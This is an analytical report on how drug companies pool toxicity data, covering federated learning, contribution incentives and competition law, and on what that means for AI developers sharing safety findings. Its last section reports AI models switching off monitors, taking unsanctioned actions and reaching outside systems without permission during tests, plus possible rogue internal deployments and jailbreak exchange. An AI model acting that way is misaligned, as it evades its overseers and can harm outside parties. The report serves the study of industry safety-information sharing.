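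The partners rejected a stronger protection, differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single compound, because it made the predictions too inaccurate. They also assumed that members might spy but would not sabotage the training, because a saboteur would damage its own model too.

Finished models can also reveal which molecules they were trained on. *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy* (Krüger, Östman and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that need only a model's answers, which an outsider could get if a company offered its model online. The attackers also knew how the company had trained the model and what kind of molecules it had used. For models trained on 859 molecules to predict whether a drug enters the brain, each attack typically identified 9 to 26 of the molecules without a false alarm,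 compared with 2 by chance. For one typical model, two attacks together identified 53.

Models trained on tens of thousands of molecules leaked a smaller share of them, and models that represented molecules as graphs of atoms and bonds leaked least. Molecules with the rarer result were the most exposed. In the hERG data, 4% of the molecules blocked the channel, but these made up more than half of the identified molecules in nine of twelve comparisons. A company would probably most want to hide these molecules, because they carry a risk to the heart.

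MELLODDY's models were probably less vulnerable to leaks than these, because the companies trained them on millions of compounds and kept their output layers private. A joint model of animal toxicity would be more vulnerable, because even eTOX had only 597 compounds with comparable studies, fewer than the 859 in the test with the most leakage.

### What the companies gave up by not reading each other's data

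The companies in MELLODDY could not look up one another's data. If Lilly, Amgen and Pfizer had trained a joint model on their BACE1 compounds, for example, a fourth company might have used it to predict that a similar molecule could damage the eyes. But Pfizer's scientists would not have seen the other companies' structures, which they needed to confirm that a second enzyme was the cause.

The joint model might give a slightly better prediction to the toxicologist worried about a molecule with the same ring of atoms as QX-7. But the toxicologist could not see the doses, judge whether the damage mattered, or ask QX-7's owner why the project had failed. Companies also could not spot mistakes in each other's data. Regulators would face the same problem. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a 2026 review, argues that they will accept such models only if developers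 prove them on shared benchmarks.

In return, the companies had much less to approve than in eTOX, where each report needed its own approval. MELLODDY's members approved a platform, chose which assays to include, and then trained on millions of compounds without showing them to rivals. Part of the difference came from how the data was stored rather than from secrecy, since the assay results were already in company databases, while eTOX had to extract its data from old reports.

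This method would be harder to use on the animal studies. The eTOX modellers and toxicologists had to examine the findings together to decide which ones counted as liver toxicity. In a federated project, each company would have to apply the agreed rules alone, and the others could not check how it handled difficult cases. eTRANSAFE instead explored pooling raw toxicity data to build models, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*.

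### Lhasa's method: labelling public molecules

Lhasa, eTOX's honest broker, developed a form of federated learning in which the companies exchange predictions instead of changes to model weights. Each company trains a private "teacher" model on its own data and uses it to label more than 300,000 public molecules as active or inactive against a protein. Lhasa combines the labels and selects 20,000 confidently labeled molecules, half active and half inactive if there are enough of each. It then trains a "student" model on them, which each company can refine on its own data.

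Seven companies tried Lhasa's product, Effiris, at an event where Roche compared it with in-house models. *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology* (Bassani, Brigo and Andrews-Morger, 2023) describes Roche's results for five proteins linked to side effects. The scientists trained models on compounds Roche had tested before 2020 and predicted the results for newer ones, much as they would in a real project.

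They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. Roche's own models did best on two proteins, including hERG. Effiris, refined on Roche's data, did best on two others, and the fifth was nearly a tie. Even the best models were sometimes poor. The top score for COX2, the target of some painkillers, was only 0.29.

Roche scored Effiris only on molecules that the program classed as similar enough to its training data, but scored its own models on every molecule, which favoured Effiris in the comparison. Roche's models had the advantage of careful tuning, which the event's rules prevented participants from doing with Effiris. The clearest benefit of the federated data was that it increased the share of Roche's new molecules for which Effiris could make a reliable prediction.

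Bassani and colleagues point out that the student learns from the teachers' predictions, so it can inherit their errors. They expect smaller companies to gain most, and think each company should contribute in proportion to its size. They consider the privacy risk small because anything an attacker traced would be about public molecules. However, a company's unusually confident labels for one family of public molecules could suggest what it has been working on.

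Sabnis and Delaunois (2025), who both work for the Belgian company UCB, give a more favourable account in *Data-driven federated learning in drug discovery with knowledge distillation*. They say that eight companies used the method and that the resulting models beat those built from individual data sets. Both helped write the scientific paper they describe. Roche's account is more useful to a large company considering the method, because it shows where Roche's own models were better.

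### Federated networks in 2025 and 2026

Several newer projects have borrowed from MELLODDY, mostly to predict how the body handles drugs and how they perform in laboratory safety tests. Apheris runs a network of five companies, with two more joining, whose models have a shared body and private output layers, as MELLODDY's did. Apheris says it tests every model for leaks before release. Its *ADMET Network* claims that all five members' models improved when trained on more than 960,000 measurements from 710 assays. These are the vendor's own figures, and a positive median improvement can still be very small.

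Eli Lilly gives other companies access to some of its models through its TuneLab platform, and in return they let Lilly train the models on their data. Amsen reports that Lilly interviews applicants to avoid lopsided contributions, and had accepted about 50 of more than 600. Unlike MELLODDY, TuneLab centres on one drug company, which decides who may join.

FAITE is a project for biological drugs such as antibodies, with a pilot among five companies. Its members still wanted a neutral party and chose the law firm Faegre Drinker. The firm's *FAITE Assisted in Leveraging Federated Learning to Develop Predictive Models* (2026) describes how it collected information from the companies and produced anonymised analyses to guide the work. Federated learning removes the need for a broker to hold the data, but someone still has to check whether the companies' data are compatible.

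In Japan, a publicly backed project that ran from 2020 to 2025 has already led to a commercial product. BiopharmaTrend reports that the Tokyo company Elix now sells models trained on data from 16 drug companies. This makes leakage from finished models more pressing, because the customers include companies that never signed the project's agreements.

None of these networks solves the shortage of animal data. BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) notes that the method cannot help when the whole industry has too few observations, as it does on how drugs behave in living bodies. Ola Engkvist, an AstraZeneca chemist who worked on MELLODDY, told Amsen that companies might do better to generate new data together and publish them than to build more complex federated systems. AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, a project that does this, but the project measures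 how small molecules interact with proteins, not what they do to animals.

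## Why rivals contributed, and why they held back

The projects differed in who paid, who held the data and who could see it.

| Project | Funder | Host | What companies shared | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eTOX | EU and companies | Lhasa | Results of animal studies | Members, except for confidential structures |
| eTRANSAFE | EU and companies | Lhasa | Records of single animals | Members, except for what the owner closed |
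| VICT3R | EU and industry | Pompeu Fabra University | Records of control animals | Partners with a data-sharing agreement |
| DataCelerate | Member companies | Accenture | Animal studies, searchable by target | Members |
| Predictive Safety Testing Consortium | US government and companies | C-Path | Safety tests and animal results | Members and regulators |
| ToxCast | EPA | EPA | Failed drugs for the EPA to test | Anyone could see the test results |
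| MELLODDY | EU and companies | None for the data | Encrypted adjustments to a joint model | No company saw another's data |

They also differed in what a company had to give and what it got back.

| Project | Contribution rule | Main reward | Known shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| eTOX | Each company chose, with no target for open data | Rivals' results and a searchable copy of its own | Some companies gave less than they should have |
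| eTRANSAFE | Each company chose | Rivals' results, linked to human data | Members could not see 91% of the data at the halfway point |
| VICT3R | No published minimum | Fewer control animals | Lacked some measurements that EMA recommends |
| DataCelerate | One compound a year (2018) | Comparisons with drugs for the same target | Only seven members in 2021 |
| Predictive Safety Testing Consortium | Members agreed what each would collect | Regulators accept the tests | Only one of the first seven kidney markers had data from two companies |
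| ToxCast | Voluntary | Free screening | Too few drugs for each kind of harm |
| MELLODDY | All ten companies joined every round | Better predictions for its own tests | Small gains and no animal studies |

### What a company gains by giving little

Sarntivijai and colleagues describe the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by holding back, whatever the others do, but if all hold back, they end up worse off than if they had all cooperated. A company that joins a data pool takes on more risk with every compound it contributes, so it does best to contribute as few as possible.

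The eTOX totals show how strong the temptation to hold back data can be. If the 13 companies had contributed equal shares of the 1,947 compounds, each would have given about 150 and seen about 1,797 from the others. A company that gave only 10 would still have seen the same 1,797.

Contributing also has costs. Suppose seeing one rival compound is worth 1 unit to a company. Clearing and preparing one of its own compounds costs 2 units, and the risk that a rival will exploit the data, or that they will leak, costs another 1. The company's net gain is then

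compounds seen − 3 × compounds given

| | Other 12 companies give 150 each | Other 12 companies give 10 each |
|---|---|---|
| Company gives 150 | 1,797 − 450 = 1,347 | 120 − 450 = −330 |
| Company gives 10 | 1,797 − 30 = 1,767 | 120 − 30 = 90 |

The company does better by giving 10 compounds in both columns. But if all 13 companies do this, each gains 90 units instead of 1,347. Sharing an extra compound leaves its owner 3 units worse off and the other companies 12 units better off in total, so the group loses when the owner withholds it.

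The units are invented, and the calculation treats all compounds as equally useful and equally sensitive. The dilemma remains with other numbers as long as a company loses something by giving a compound, but less than 12 units. If the loss is more than 12, the companies would be right not to share.

Sarntivijai and colleagues cite UK Biobank, a large British research database, as proof that large-scale sharing can benefit everyone. But its health data come from volunteers rather than competing companies, so it doesn't explain why a company would add its own secrets to a pool. It shows only that a big pool is valuable, which is already a premise of the dilemma.

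The eTOX companies gave far more than the calculation predicts. One reason may be that they dealt with each other for seven years. An equal share comes to about 21 compounds a year, so a company that gave nothing for a year would save about 64 units. If the others then withheld their own compounds for a year, that company would lose access to about 257 new ones. This threat works only if the others notice and are willing to act. The eTOX partners tracked reports every month, so they could probably tell who was behind, but there is no published record of them punishing anyone.

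### Rules that change the choice

A minimum contribution prevents members from giving almost nothing. If every member must give 100 compounds, a company that joins sees 1,200 and gives up 300 units, for a gain of 900. That is ten times what it gains when everyone gives 10. The company still has no reason to give more than 100, and it can fill its quota with its oldest and least interesting compounds.

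A high minimum can also drive away the companies with the most sensitive archives. If a company loses 20 units of value instead of 3 for each compound it gives, a minimum of 100 compounds means it would lose 2,000 units for access worth 1,200, so it stays out. DataCelerate avoided this by setting a minimum of only one compound a year, about a twentieth of an equal share in eTOX. In 2021 TransCelerate reported that BioCelerate was still working on a strategy to increase the volume of data and the use of its platform.

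Another rule would give each company access in proportion to its contribution. A company that gave 10 compounds instead of 150 would see a fifteenth of the others' data, or about 120 compounds, for a net gain of 90 units. For each compound it added, it would lose 3 units but gain access to about 12 more of the others' compounds, so it would want to give its full share.

But this rule keeps companies that gave little from seeing data already in the pool. A toxicologist at one of them might miss a warning about kidney damage, even though sharing it would take almost no extra work. The partners would also have to decide what counts as an equal contribution, since data on ten compounds is worth more if it includes their structures and targets.

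None of the animal-data pools seems to have given companies access strictly in proportion to the data they contributed. The eTOX User Board came closest, by considering new data when it set customers' fees after the grant ended. MELLODDY's design had some of the same effect because each company received predictions only for its own assays. A company that kept an assay out of the training would have had to adapt the joint model to that assay on its own.

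A company may also benefit from preparing its own data. Briggs points out in *Collaborate to accumulate* that companies often protect archives they cannot use themselves. If a searchable copy of its own reports is worth 2 units per compound, contributing leaves the company 1 unit worse off instead of 3. It still does better by giving little, but it is less tempted to. If the copy is worth 4 units, the company gains from contributing even when nobody else does.

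However, a company could get most of that benefit by digitising its archive without sharing it. The benefit is a reason to share only if the project provides something the company could not easily make alone. In eTOX, this was the common vocabulary, the outside checks and the search software. By the time of DataCelerate, the FDA's SEND requirement had already made companies prepare many of their files, so sharing took less work but companies also had less to gain from it.

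### Which explanations fit the evidence

Sanz and colleagues credit six things with overcoming the companies' reluctance in eTOX: the consortium agreement, software that ran behind each company's firewall, the honest broker, trust built through working together, political pressure to share data, and a snowball effect. They were describing their own project and had no comparison group. The other projects provide a rough comparison and allow us to consider two more possible explanations, public funding and the low competitive value of some data.

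The best-supported explanation is that companies shared data more readily when it had little competitive value. Within eTRANSAFE, under the same broker, contract and funding, they agreed to share control-animal records freely but restricted access to most of their other early donations. The comparison is imperfect because sharing control records was also expected to directly reduce the number of animals needed.

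The other cases fit the same pattern. Companies shared data on common solvents, well-known kidney poisons and impurities in medicines already on sale. Sanz and colleagues claim more broadly that sharing is easier because companies do not mainly compete on safety. That may help explain why toxicity pools exist, but it cannot explain why companies shared some safety data and hid the rest. Schering fought in court to keep its safety studies secret, so at least some of them had competitive value.

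An honest broker seems to do more to get companies to deposit data than to get them to show it to rivals. Lhasa hosted both eTOX, where three quarters of the compounds eventually had visible structures, and eTRANSAFE, where members could see only 9% of the data halfway through the project. The figures measure different things at different stages, but the choice of broker doesn't easily explain such a large gap. Sarntivijai and colleagues think a non-profit broker is easier to trust, which is plausible, but DataCelerate's members accepted Accenture, a commercial company, and MELLODDY's members trusted audited software instead of a data host.

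BioCelerate's members paid for their own pool, so public funding was not necessary. BioCentury reported that in 2016 the members were still looking for other safe areas in which to collaborate. Public money may still have increased how much companies shared. It paid for the universities and small firms that built the eTOX tools, and it committed the companies to a long project with regular reports to a funder. But eTOX also had more companies than BioCelerate, a different host and different rules, so we cannot tell how much of its larger output came from the funding.

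The effect of contracts is even harder to judge, because all the pools had them. No company gave rivals its secret structures without one, which suggests that some agreement is necessary. But a contract did not guarantee sharing, since the eTRANSAFE partners' contract allowed each owner to keep its data closed.

Trust among scientists probably made some difference. Graziano, who led DataCelerate's toxicology project, told Ross that he had once avoided such collaborations because he thought his own approach was best, but later realised that his competitors felt the same way about theirs. Within months of DataCelerate's launch, he saw members become more willing to share details of their compounds. His impression is weak evidence because he wanted the project to grow.

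Many of the companies and scientists in eTOX also took part in eTRANSAFE, so if trust had been the main obstacle, eTRANSAFE should have started out much more open. The companies did donate studies faster, but they kept most of them closed. The comparison is imperfect because the new records were more detailed and may have concerned more recent drugs.

Pressure for openness is the least convincing item on the eTOX list. Sanz and colleagues give the example of the FAIR principles, which call for data that others can find, access, combine and reuse. But these principles appeared in 2016, the final year of eTOX, when most of the data had already arrived. Older demands for openness may have had some influence, but companies that mainly wanted to satisfy them would be unlikely to have chosen DataCelerate, which is closed to outsiders, or MELLODDY, where nobody can read the data.

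Imitation helps explain why companies joined, but not how much data they gave. Sanofi and Servier asked to join eTOX after it had started, and Lhasa's nitrosamine pool grew from six members to 14. Briggs warns that companies that stay out will fall behind those that take part, though her employer runs several pools and the warning also promotes its business. DataCelerate shows that interest does not always lead to membership. Graziano reported in 2018 that many other companies were considering joining, but BioCelerate had grown only from six members to seven by 2021.

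Regulators, whom the eTOX list leaves out, gave companies several reasons to share. They required the SEND files that made data easy to copy, and they accepted the tests that C-Path's members developed. According to Briggs, a regulator who has seen a pattern across several companies' drugs can also question a new application, and the applicant may then face delays and extra studies. Rivals who pool their data have a chance to anticipate such questions.

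Regulators could offer more rewards of this kind. *Sharing is caring*, a paper on rare diseases, argues that companies share too little because no business model pays them for it. It recommends that regulators specify when companies can use pooled data to meet regulatory requirements. DataCelerate's 2018 agreement, by contrast, barred members from giving the data to health authorities.

### What competition law allows

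Governments normally want rival companies to keep secrets from each other. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and coordinated behaviour that restrict competition. The European Union's note to the OECD, *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), explains that exchanging information can by itself break this rule, even if the companies never agree on a price.

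The law addresses two dangers. An exchange can help companies coordinate, because each learns what the others plan to do. It can also disadvantage companies outside it.

Authorities judge the first danger by what the information reveals. Prices, costs, production plans and plans to enter or leave a market are sensitive, while technical issues that concern the whole industry usually are not. Old information and combined figures are less risky than recent facts about a named company.

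Suppose the owner of QX-7, the invented asthma drug, abandoned it 15 years ago. A table of kidney damage in rats given the drug is old and technical, and a rival probably couldn't use it to predict what the owner will do next. If QX-7 is still in development, a rival might infer from the same table that the owner is about to give up on asthma. Sharing the table would then be much closer to sharing a plan to leave a market. According to Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements*, the European Commission also treats exchanges about future product characteristics that matter to consumers as restrictions "by object", which means it doesn't have to prove that they had harmful effects.

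The age at which information becomes harmless depends partly on how far back companies in the industry normally look when making decisions. Drug development is slow, so a five-year-old study could still be relevant to a company's plans.

Listening can also be risky, because if one company reveals a sensitive plan at a meeting, the law presumes that competitors who heard it will use it. A competitor can rebut this by publicly distancing itself from the exchange or reporting it to the authorities. A toxicologist at a consortium meeting should therefore object if someone starts to discuss a launch date, rather than stay quiet.

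The Commission revised its guidelines in 2023. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, they advise companies that pool data to exchange only what they need for the purpose. Companies can appoint an independent trustee to run the pool, or use clean teams, which are separate groups that receive and process the sensitive information. Each company should see only its own data and the combined results of the others.

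MELLODDY's encrypted totals fit this advice well. eTOX went further than the advice allows for sensitive data, since members could read each other's individual studies, often with the chemical structures. The guidelines came after eTOX had ended, but even with a broker, a similar project today would need data too old or too technical to reveal commercial plans. A third party that passes sensitive information between competitors can itself be liable, so Lhasa would have had its own reasons to be careful.

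eTRANSAFE planned to hide the target, the disease and the company's name. This protects trade secrets and also removes much of the information that concerns competition authorities. Because the same step addresses both concerns, it is hard to tell why a company withheld a particular study. Its lawyers could have refused because a rival might exploit the data, because the exchange might be illegal, or both.

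The usual remedy for the prisoner's dilemma can cause the second danger, harm to outsiders. A pool discourages free riders by shutting out companies that do not contribute. But if the data become essential and most of the industry belongs, shutting out the rest can be illegal. The European Union's note gives the example of Insurance Ireland, whose members shared data on car insurance claims to detect fraud and together held 98% of the market.

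The toxicity pools were much less exposed to this problem. Companies outside eTOX could request data during the project and buy access afterwards. DataCelerate is open only to members, but other companies can apply to join, and its seven members are far from the whole industry. The risk would grow if a closed pool became so large and useful that outsiders could not compete without it.

Some joint research is also exempt from Article 101. Latham & Watkins' *Revised Horizontal Regime* (2023) reports that the current exemption for research and development agreements runs until 30 June 2035. Companies that build models together have a stronger case for the exemption than companies that only exchange files.

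In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the harm an information exchange does to competition against its benefits. From 2000 the two federal competition agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that the guidelines included "safety zones" to make the agencies' decisions more predictable. BioCelerate began while the guidelines were in force.

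The agencies withdrew them in December 2024. The law did not change, but companies lost the official explanation of how the agencies would apply it. In early 2026 the FTC and the Department of Justice asked for comments on possible replacements, including guidance on data sharing. They were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

American companies can also reduce their risk by registering a joint research project under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. Registration does not make an illegal exchange legal, but a company that wins an antitrust case against the project's members may receive only its actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount. The Department of Justice (2026) published a notice that the Pistoia Alliance, a life-science collaboration, had updated its list of members to keep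 this protection.

No competition authority appears to have challenged any of the toxicity pools, which is reassuring. But the consortia have published little about the legal advice they received, so other industries cannot simply reuse that advice.

### Whether companies shared only what had little value

After a 2019 conference session on data sharing, Barrett observed that most real sharing in the drug industry still happened in precompetitive areas or where there was little or no profit, such as childhood cancer and rare diseases. A critic could say the same of the toxicity pools, arguing that the companies gave up data that no longer mattered to them and faced no prisoner's dilemma because they had nothing to lose.

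Drug companies probably chose to share results whose release would do them very little harm. Nearly a fifth of the eTOX compounds were approved drugs. *Big pharma shares substance data to decrease animal testing*, in European Pharmaceutical Review, reports that companies have also given archived data to ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, free of charge. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would not give data away without getting any in return.

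Data that are of little use to their owner can be very useful to other companies. A company learns almost nothing new from its results on one abandoned compound that damaged rats' livers. When pooled with data on hundreds of other compounds, those results can help show which chemical groups tend to go with liver damage. Pools work best with this kind of data, because the owner loses little by sharing it and the other companies gain.

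Briggs gives an example of pooling that needed surprisingly few compounds. Toxicologists often keep some extra animals alive after dosing stops to see whether the harm reverses. In an initiative led by Britain's NC3Rs and its medicines regulator, 32 organisations pooled 259 studies of 137 compounds, about four compounds each, and found that companies could use up to 66% fewer of these recovery animals. The question was about study design, so the answer did not depend on anyone's most secret chemistry.

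The same reply does not work for read-across, because the companies most likely to have tested similar molecules compete for the same market and so have the strongest reasons to keep their results private. The pools did contain useful data, despite the critic's claim, but they were weakest on the newest compounds, as the critic says.

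## What carries over to safety findings at AI developers

AI developers hold four main kinds of safety finding that they could pool. Each has a rough counterpart in the drug industry.

| Finding | Example | Nearest drug counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation result | A model's score on a test of whether it will help build a weapon | A toxicity study |
| Failed safety method | Training meant to stop a model from lying that only made the lies harder to spot | An abandoned compound |
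| Incident | An AI agent breaks into a real company's computers during a test | An injury in a human trial |
| Sign of misalignment | A model switches off the program that monitors it | A raised liver enzyme |

A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend.

### What AI developers share now

Rival developers share safety findings mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit launched in July 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out its scope, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

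The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the three categories of information that the agreement covers. Members can share information about flaws in their models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards); threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. Recipients may use the information only for listed purposes, all related to safety and security.

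These categories suit misuse better than misalignment. "Model autonomy" counts as a dangerous capability, but a failed safety method does not clearly fit any category.

In its first year, members exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The forum does not say how many items they exchanged or who contributed them. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public either, so outsiders cannot tell how the members would enforce it.

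In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also worked together directly by running safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that they tested only models that were already public, possibly because they feared that regulators would object to anything deeper.

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration known as the Paris Call (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. They also called rapid alert systems essential.

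The wording on incidents is much weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they have not yet agreed to build one. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### What METR learned from a private report

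METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has seen more of AI developers' restricted material than rival developers have. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and gave METR the internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the part about misaligned models.

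Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they based this more on the models' limited abilities than on Anthropic's safeguards and training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The restricted material therefore changed an expert judgement, which is good evidence that outsiders need to see it. Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

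METR was in much the same position as an eTOX modeller who had signed a secrecy agreement, but the modeller used the hidden data to build a tool for all the members, whereas METR published an assessment. A rival could learn from the review that Anthropic's monitoring had weaknesses, but couldn't use the withheld examples to check its own monitoring for the same ones. Such a review helps hold a company to account but does much less to spread what the company has learned.

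METR's access has since grown. A Japanese news article, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, and that it had no veto over their published risk analysis. Anthropic could still remove confidential details, and it soon used that right heavily.

### A neutral host

Drug companies trusted Lhasa because it developed no drugs, had run smaller data clubs for them, and could not release data without the owner's consent. The Frontier Model Forum is the closest AI counterpart. It has the legal and technical systems for confidential exchange, and since 2025 it has built a track record with material that is fairly safe to share. A pool depends mainly on its contributors' trust, so it matters less that outsiders may doubt an organisation whose members are the companies.

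METR has also handled confidential information from several rival companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information could appear in the joint public report.

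The companies had no right to approve the joint report itself, but any of them could have quietly withdrawn before clearing its own information for release. METR also sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions, and it tried not to encourage comparisons between the companies.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR cannot check Anthropic because METR's staff have social ties to AI companies, it has too few people, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. These are serious objections to METR as an auditor, but they matter less for an organization that hosts pooled findings, since Lhasa also depended on its members' goodwill.

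Lhasa never told the public whether a member's drug was dangerous, though. A company has a reason to share less if it expects the organisation hosting the data to judge it, so hosting and auditing probably belong in separate organisations. The auditor is still needed because a host sees only what companies choose to deposit.

Government institutes can fill either role. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found unwanted behaviour by two companies' models during one set of cybersecurity tests. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events involved its own model and the rest involved models from "another lab". Readers could guess which lab because AISI had published a report about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Withholding a company's name protects it much less in an industry with a handful of leading developers than it did among the 13 members of eTOX.

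### Secrecy levels and clearance rules

Sharing data at different levels of secrecy worked in eTOX because a company could remove a compound's structure without changing its toxicity results. AI developers do something similar when they write public and private versions of a report, but shortening an argument can change its message.

In an example from *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up the company's research, though not yet by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Both versions are defensible, but the public one would probably have reassured readers more.

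AI developers have one safeguard that eTOX lacked. METR can disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

For clearance, an AI developer could adopt a general rule, as Bayer did, and sort its findings with questions such as these:

- Has the company already released the model?
- Has it fixed the flaw?
- Would the description help someone misuse a model?
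- Would it reveal a training method or an unreleased capability?

Existing policies seem far less definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's promise to share information at 50% because the promise used phrases such as "may" and "aim to". *On closed-door AI safety research* cites current and former employees who describe safety research that was embargoed for a long time or never released. The author calls this evidence limited and anecdotal.

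A private channel between AI developers probably needs a standing rule too. Legal departments in eTOX often refused by default to share reports, even though only members would receive them. This gives some reason to doubt the suggestion, in the online comment about the forum, that lawyers and press officers might approve sharing with other developers more readily than publication.

The rule would also have to deal with regulators. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if telling a rival about a problem creates a duty to report it to the government. That concern is reasonable for minor problems and near misses, but it is a weak reason to keep serious incidents secret, since the government may be the only body able to protect people outside the companies.

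### A common vocabulary for incidents

The companies and AISI have described similar events in different words. OpenAI counted 19 events and wrote that models "went beyond the scope of testing." Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes "unsanctioned actions" in nine of 43 test runs. One run can contain several events, so a database that compared these numbers directly would be misleading.

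The eTOX partners solved a similar problem by recording the organ and the damage separately. A pool of AI safety findings could have separate fields for what the model did, which system it affected, what its instructions allowed, and whether anyone was harmed. Judgements about the model's motives should go in another field, because experts can agree that a model opened a forbidden connection but disagree about why.

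Pathologists had an easier starting point because a rat's liver stays the same from one decade to the next, while AI developers keep inventing new kinds of agents and tools. The eTOX curators still needed years. The Paris signatories want to align how they classify incidents, and this will take regular work by people who read the records. Keeping each developer's original wording, as eTOX did, would let those people correct mistakes later.

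### Minimum contributions

DataCelerate could require one compound a year because members can count compounds. AI findings have no such unit, since one incident report may cover a single test run or hundreds. A quota of incidents would also be easier for a careless developer to fill than for a careful one.

A quota of tests would work better. Each member could run an agreed set of tests on every new model and share all the results, including those that found no problems. Members of the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium similarly agreed on what data each company would collect. But members could still hide incidents that happened outside the agreed tests.

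AI developers may have a stronger reason than drug companies to help their rivals avoid failure. A failed drug mainly hurts its owner, but a serious AI accident could harm the public and bring new restrictions on every developer. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that collaboration can give each developer a stake in the others' safety. Developers would still be tempted to share little, because even one that shared nothing would benefit from a safer industry.

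### Starting with the least sensitive findings

The drug companies' practice of sharing useful findings that reveal little about their products carries over best, because AI developers have such findings too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argued similarly for joint research on solutions to safety problems, because it would expose little and give rivals little advantage.

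Developers have since begun sharing in roughly that way, with jailbreaks and tests of released models. *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary for companies that buy AI, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began sharing signs of Chinese attempts to copy their models. Copying threatens all three companies' sales, so this shows that the channel works but is little evidence of whether they would share embarrassing findings.

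Sharing the easy data does not necessarily lead companies to share the harder data. eTRANSAFE's control records were open, but its drug studies were mostly closed. In AI, the equivalent gap is between released models and the ones companies use internally. METR concluded from its pilot that internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, and tests of released models reveal little about this risk.

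Sharing failed safety methods would be a sensible next step. A developer gains little by keeping a useless method secret, and rivals who knew about it could avoid wasting months on it. The risk is that disclosing it would reveal what the developer is trying now.

### Joint models

Felstead lists joint models for safety testing among the ways developers could collaborate. Developers could, for example, build a shared filter that recognises requests for help with a weapon. Each could train it on its own users' misuse attempts and, like the MELLODDY companies, share only encrypted adjustments.

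MELLODDY worked because its members had millions of measurements and a common way to describe molecules. Among AI safety findings, misuse attempts come closest to meeting those conditions, since they are plentiful and mostly text. But a filter trained on them could memorise parts of users' conversations, so developers would have to test it for leaks.

Serious misalignment incidents are much too rare to train a joint model on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained access to outside systems without permission. Engineers cannot train a reliable detector on four examples, or on 24 if six developers each have four. They would learn more by reading about the incidents, but a joint model would keep each developer's records hidden from the others.

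### Where the comparison breaks down

Drug companies have to run standard tests, so every large one has an archive of broadly similar studies. The EU's AI Act requires some evaluation of the most powerful models, but AI developers still choose many of their own tests and decide how thoroughly to look for problems.

A developer that never searched its transcripts (records of what a model did) for incidents would have nothing to report, and might look safer than one that did. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it discovered that the scan had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

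A pool can partly correct for this by recording how many transcripts each company searched and how. A pool can also start without standardised records, as eTOX did with paper reports in many languages and formats. But eTOX could only pool studies that companies had already run.

**An AI finding can be dangerous or valuable in itself.** A working jailbreak is evidence of a flaw and also a tool for exploiting it, whereas a rival can't learn how to make a drug from data showing that the drug damaged a rat's liver. Developers can manage this by sharing a jailbreak only with companies that need to defend against it, as the forum's members already do.

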